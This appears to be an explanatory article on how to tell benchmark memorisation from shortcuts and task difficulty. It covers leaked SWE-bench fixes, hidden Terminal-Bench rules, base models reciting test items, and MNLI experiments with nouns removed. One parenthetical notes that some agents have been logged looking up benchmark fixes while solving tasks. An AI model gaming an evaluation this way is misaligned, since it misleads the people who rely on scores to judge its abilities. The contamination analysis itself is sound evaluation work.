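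The study concludes that the models may have overfitted to familiar tasks, but the changed tasks could simply be harder, because they add a requirement that an agent can fail to meet. If an agent meets the new requirement in 81% of the tasks it could originally do, its score falls from 83.8% to 68.0% without any overfitting. The last column shows that almost the same percentage would explain the drop for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. We would expect similar percentages if the changes made the tasks harder for all models, but two equally overfitted models would also produce them.

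Several checks could separate the two explanations. Programmers who have seen neither version could try both, or testers could run a model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out. Testers could also change the task without making it harder, such as by swapping one required filename for another, and read the failed attempts. An agent that uses the old filename after being told to use a new one is probably repeating something familiar, while a mistake in the new code may only mean that the code was difficult to write.

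The problem is worse when the change is large. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 programming problems in Python and in five obscure programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python but no more than 11% in any of the others, even with the documentation in the prompt. Python has at least 340 times as many public projects as any of these languages, so the models had certainly seen much less of them. But the inventors of some of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything. A good Python programmer would struggle with them too, so the drop doesn't show that the models had merely memorised Python solutions.

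### Details that were not in the task

A single item can give much more direct evidence. If a model writes out a specific detail of a test that was not in its input and that it could not have worked out, it must have learned that detail in training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples from the benchmark of software repairs mentioned earlier. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns per task trying to get three other models to reveal details. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the task description and the human programmers' fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5's instructions included the programmers' fix, and it could have revealed parts of it to the other models, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this.

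These models may have learned the fixes from the public software projects and never have seen the benchmark itself. For the score, it makes no difference. (Agents that look up a fix while they work, as some logs have shown, are a separate problem.)

Right answers can also be suspicious. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and the engineers found serious faults in 59.4%. Some hidden tests required things that weren't in the task description. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called "edit_only", which wasn't in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and a rough guess at which release of the software had introduced it.

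OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation after finding that roughly 30% of the tasks were faulty, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Rules from a hidden test

In Terminal-Bench, agents carry out tasks by typing commands, and hidden tests check the results. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests, while the previous model, Kimi K3, never did.

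An agent might get such rules from the test files or the internet. Terminal-Bench 3.0 keeps the tests in a separate container that the agent can't reach, but lets it go online. The replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which used version 4.0, therefore had to distinguish rules the model remembered from rules it had looked up. It counted a rule stated during a task only if the rule appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A second test supplied the opening words of the model's reasoning, so that the model would continue by listing the instructions it had supposedly received.

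| Tasks with at least one hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When listing its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

The first row is better evidence, even though its numbers are smaller, because a model that has to list instructions will invent plausible ones, and some will match the hidden tests by luck. For example, one task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the tests check. Music textbooks give ranges for the four voices, so the model may have guessed them. A more capable model would presumably guess better, which may explain part of the difference from Kimi K3. In both rows, an automatic judge decided what counted as a match.

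Schaeffer and Räuker also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps following a hidden rule when someone edits the task to contradict it. Good guessing explains this result less easily, because a model that was only guessing what a sensible test would check should have followed the new instructions.

### Writing out the rest of the test

The main experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looks for whole test items in four base models, language models not yet trained to follow instructions. Testers usually give a base model a few solved examples and then a question. The model answers and, unless stopped, keeps writing questions and answers in the same format. The researchers let it continue and checked whether the new questions came from the same test set.

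Under their matching rule, an item counts as leaked only if the model writes out the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in one place. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the model has to reproduce the whole reference solution, so a different working program doesn't count. Items that were in the input don't count either.

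| Share of test items leaked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often wrote out the next items of the test set in order. It even reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from one of the HumanEval problems. This is very hard to explain without exposure to the test. ERNIE also scored 100% on HumanEval, so an analyst who studied only its errors there would have had no outputs to examine.

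A complete match doesn't always prove leakage. WinoGrande, another of the 20 benchmarks, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can often work out the other. All four models produced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande's items, including the two models that showed little leakage on other benchmarks, and the researchers don't count these matches as evidence of leakage.

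### No credit for leaked items

To show how much of a model's score rests on items it may have memorised, the researchers calculate an "Anti-Hack" score:

Anti-Hack score = items answered correctly and not leaked ÷ all items

If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 40 of those 90 have leaked, its score falls from 90% to 50%. Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, the results were:

| Base model | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Change in rank |
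|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 1st to 4th |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 2nd to 3rd |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 3rd to 1st |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 4th to 2nd |

ERNIE's fall from first to last doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four models. Its GSM8K score dropped from 91.21% to 17.21%, but leaked questions earn no credit and 80.1% of the questions were leaked, so it could not have scored more than 19.9%. It answered about 86% of the unleaked questions correctly, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA the figures are about 97% and 99%. Nearly all of the drop on these two benchmarks therefore comes from the scoring rule.

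The Anti-Hack score counts every leaked item as one the model could not have solved by itself, which is surely too harsh. It is best read as a lower bound on the model's performance on the benchmark, provided that the check found all the leaked items. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, recommends that leaderboards publish their leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. For ERNIE on GSM8K, that second score would be the 86%. It is probably closer to ERNIE's real ability than 17%, but the questions not flagged as leaked may be easier or harder than the others, and they may also have been in the training data.

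### Items that a model doesn't recite

If a model doesn't recite an item, the item may still have been in its training data. A model that has seen a question once, or in another format, may become more likely to choose the right answer without being able to reproduce the question. It may also be able to recite the item, but only after a different prompt. (Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score needs no recitation, but it requires many training runs.)

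HumanEval+ shows how much a strict rule can miss. It has the same problems as HumanEval, but with more tests and rewritten reference solutions. The rule flagged 96.3% of HumanEval as leaked by ERNIE but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, evidently because ERNIE wrote out the old solutions. ERNIE's Anti-Hack score on HumanEval+ can therefore include credit for problems it can recite along with working solutions. Similarly, the 0% for MATH-500 does not prove that the training set was clean.

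Looser tests have the opposite fault of counting too many questions as memorised. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hid one word or one wrong answer option in each of 513 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and asked six models to fill the gap. They counted an average of 72.5% of the questions as memorised, but their web search found only 13.8% online together with their answers. The search covered a small part of the web, but the 72.5% figure is also doubtful, because a well-informed reader can guess many missing words without having seen the question.

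Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found that this kind of test easily overcounts. They hid words in pairs of sentences, and a model recovered 43% to 70% of them, depending on the dataset. Many of the hidden words also appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the model recovered 23% to 35%.

### Sentences without nouns

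In the language benchmark MNLI, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wanted to explain why models often still answer correctly after all the nouns are deleted, which leaves many of the sentences meaningless to people. One possible reason is that the models saw MNLI in training and recognise the damaged items. Another is that the remaining words are enough to predict the answer. For example, the people who wrote MNLI's contradictions often used words like "not" and "never".

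To compare models with different scores, the researchers calculated how much of its performance above chance each one kept:

R = 100 × (score on damaged items − chance) ÷ (score on intact items − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% has an R of 100 × 36.7 ÷ 56.7, or about 65. An R of 100 means no loss, and 0 means accuracy has fallen to chance.

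Damaged sentences also pushed the models towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items with their nouns removed. Where possible, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all the items before picking the highest. The correction raised DeepSeek's R from 22 to 49, so its raw accuracy had reflected less than half of what the model kept.

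With nouns removed from the items, the models that answered directly had an R of 36 to 72 on MNLI but only 14 to 29 on ANLI, a similar benchmark designed to avoid such giveaways. Memorisation is a poor explanation for the difference, because a search of the OLMo models' public training data found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's. Items whose premises were found differed clearly from the rest in only 7 of 80 comparisons. These differences went in both directions, and chance alone would produce about four.

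The evidence for shortcuts was better. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 54.3% of MNLI right. When the researchers removed nouns, scores fell less on the items this classifier could solve than on the other items in the three models that were most robust on MNLI. The difference was 7.5 points for the largest OLMo model. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", scores fell more on the items the classifier could solve.

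### 368 new items

A search of training data can miss a paraphrased or reformatted copy of a benchmark, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also created new items. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote hypotheses for most of them, some in MNLI's style and some with instructions to avoid the known giveaways. Volunteers labelled every item without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the items on which everyone agreed. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid the giveaways and 52 pairs of sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles.

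If the models had kept their accuracy on MNLI by recognising the items, the advantage of MNLI's style should have disappeared. It did not:

| R on new items | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: no giveaways | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: no giveaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
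| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |

All eight models kept more of their score on the MNLI-style items than on the other set when nouns were removed. The order reversed for all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs. A difference in difficulty between the sets would not easily explain this reversal, but we would expect it if words like "not" give away the answers.

The new items have weaknesses. Most had only one volunteer labeller, and the hypotheses without giveaways were also longer. The models available only through a company's servers mostly didn't show the shortcut pattern on the real MNLI, so memorisation may still play a part there.

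This study shows that a model's success on damaged items is poor evidence of memorisation. It is compatible with the study on leaked items, because ERNIE could have memorised OpenBookQA while other models rely on shortcuts in MNLI.

The models may still be able to reason about intact sentences. All eight got between 93% and 98% right on the undamaged new items without giveaways. Background knowledge can also make up for missing text. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, models kept 64% to 89% of their performance above chance after the researchers removed the passages containing the evidence. There was no sign of memorisation or giveaways in the questions, so the models probably knew the answers from background knowledge.

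### Three models with the same score

Suppose that three models all score 90% on an old benchmark. Testers then write two new sets of questions that are as hard as the old ones, one in the same style and one without its giveaways (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Old items | New items, same style | New items, no giveaways | Recites old items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on memorised answers | 90% | 60% | 60% | Often |
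| Relies on shortcuts | 90% | 90% | 60% | Perhaps |
| Can do the task | 90% | 90% | 90% | Perhaps |

Reciting test items shows that a model was trained on them, but the model may still be able to do the task. Testing it on new items measures how well it does without having seen them, but doesn't show why its score fell unless the new items are as hard as the original ones.

Testers can learn more by combining the two kinds of evidence on one benchmark. They could sort the old items by whether the model recites them, then change all of them in the same way. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 70% on the recited items and from 80% to 72% on the others. The 8-point drop on the others roughly measures how much harder the changes made the tasks. Accuracy on the recited items fell by 25 points, so about 17 of those points probably come from memorisation. This estimate may be too low, because some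 of the other items may also have been in the training data.

Researchers can't yet connect the two findings about Kimi K3.1 Pro, because they come from different benchmarks. Its score fell when researchers changed tasks from DeepSWE, but the hidden rules it stated came from Terminal-Bench. To connect the findings, researchers would have to check whether the same agent recalls details of the DeepSWE tasks, and whether it fails most often on changed versions of the tasks it recalls.
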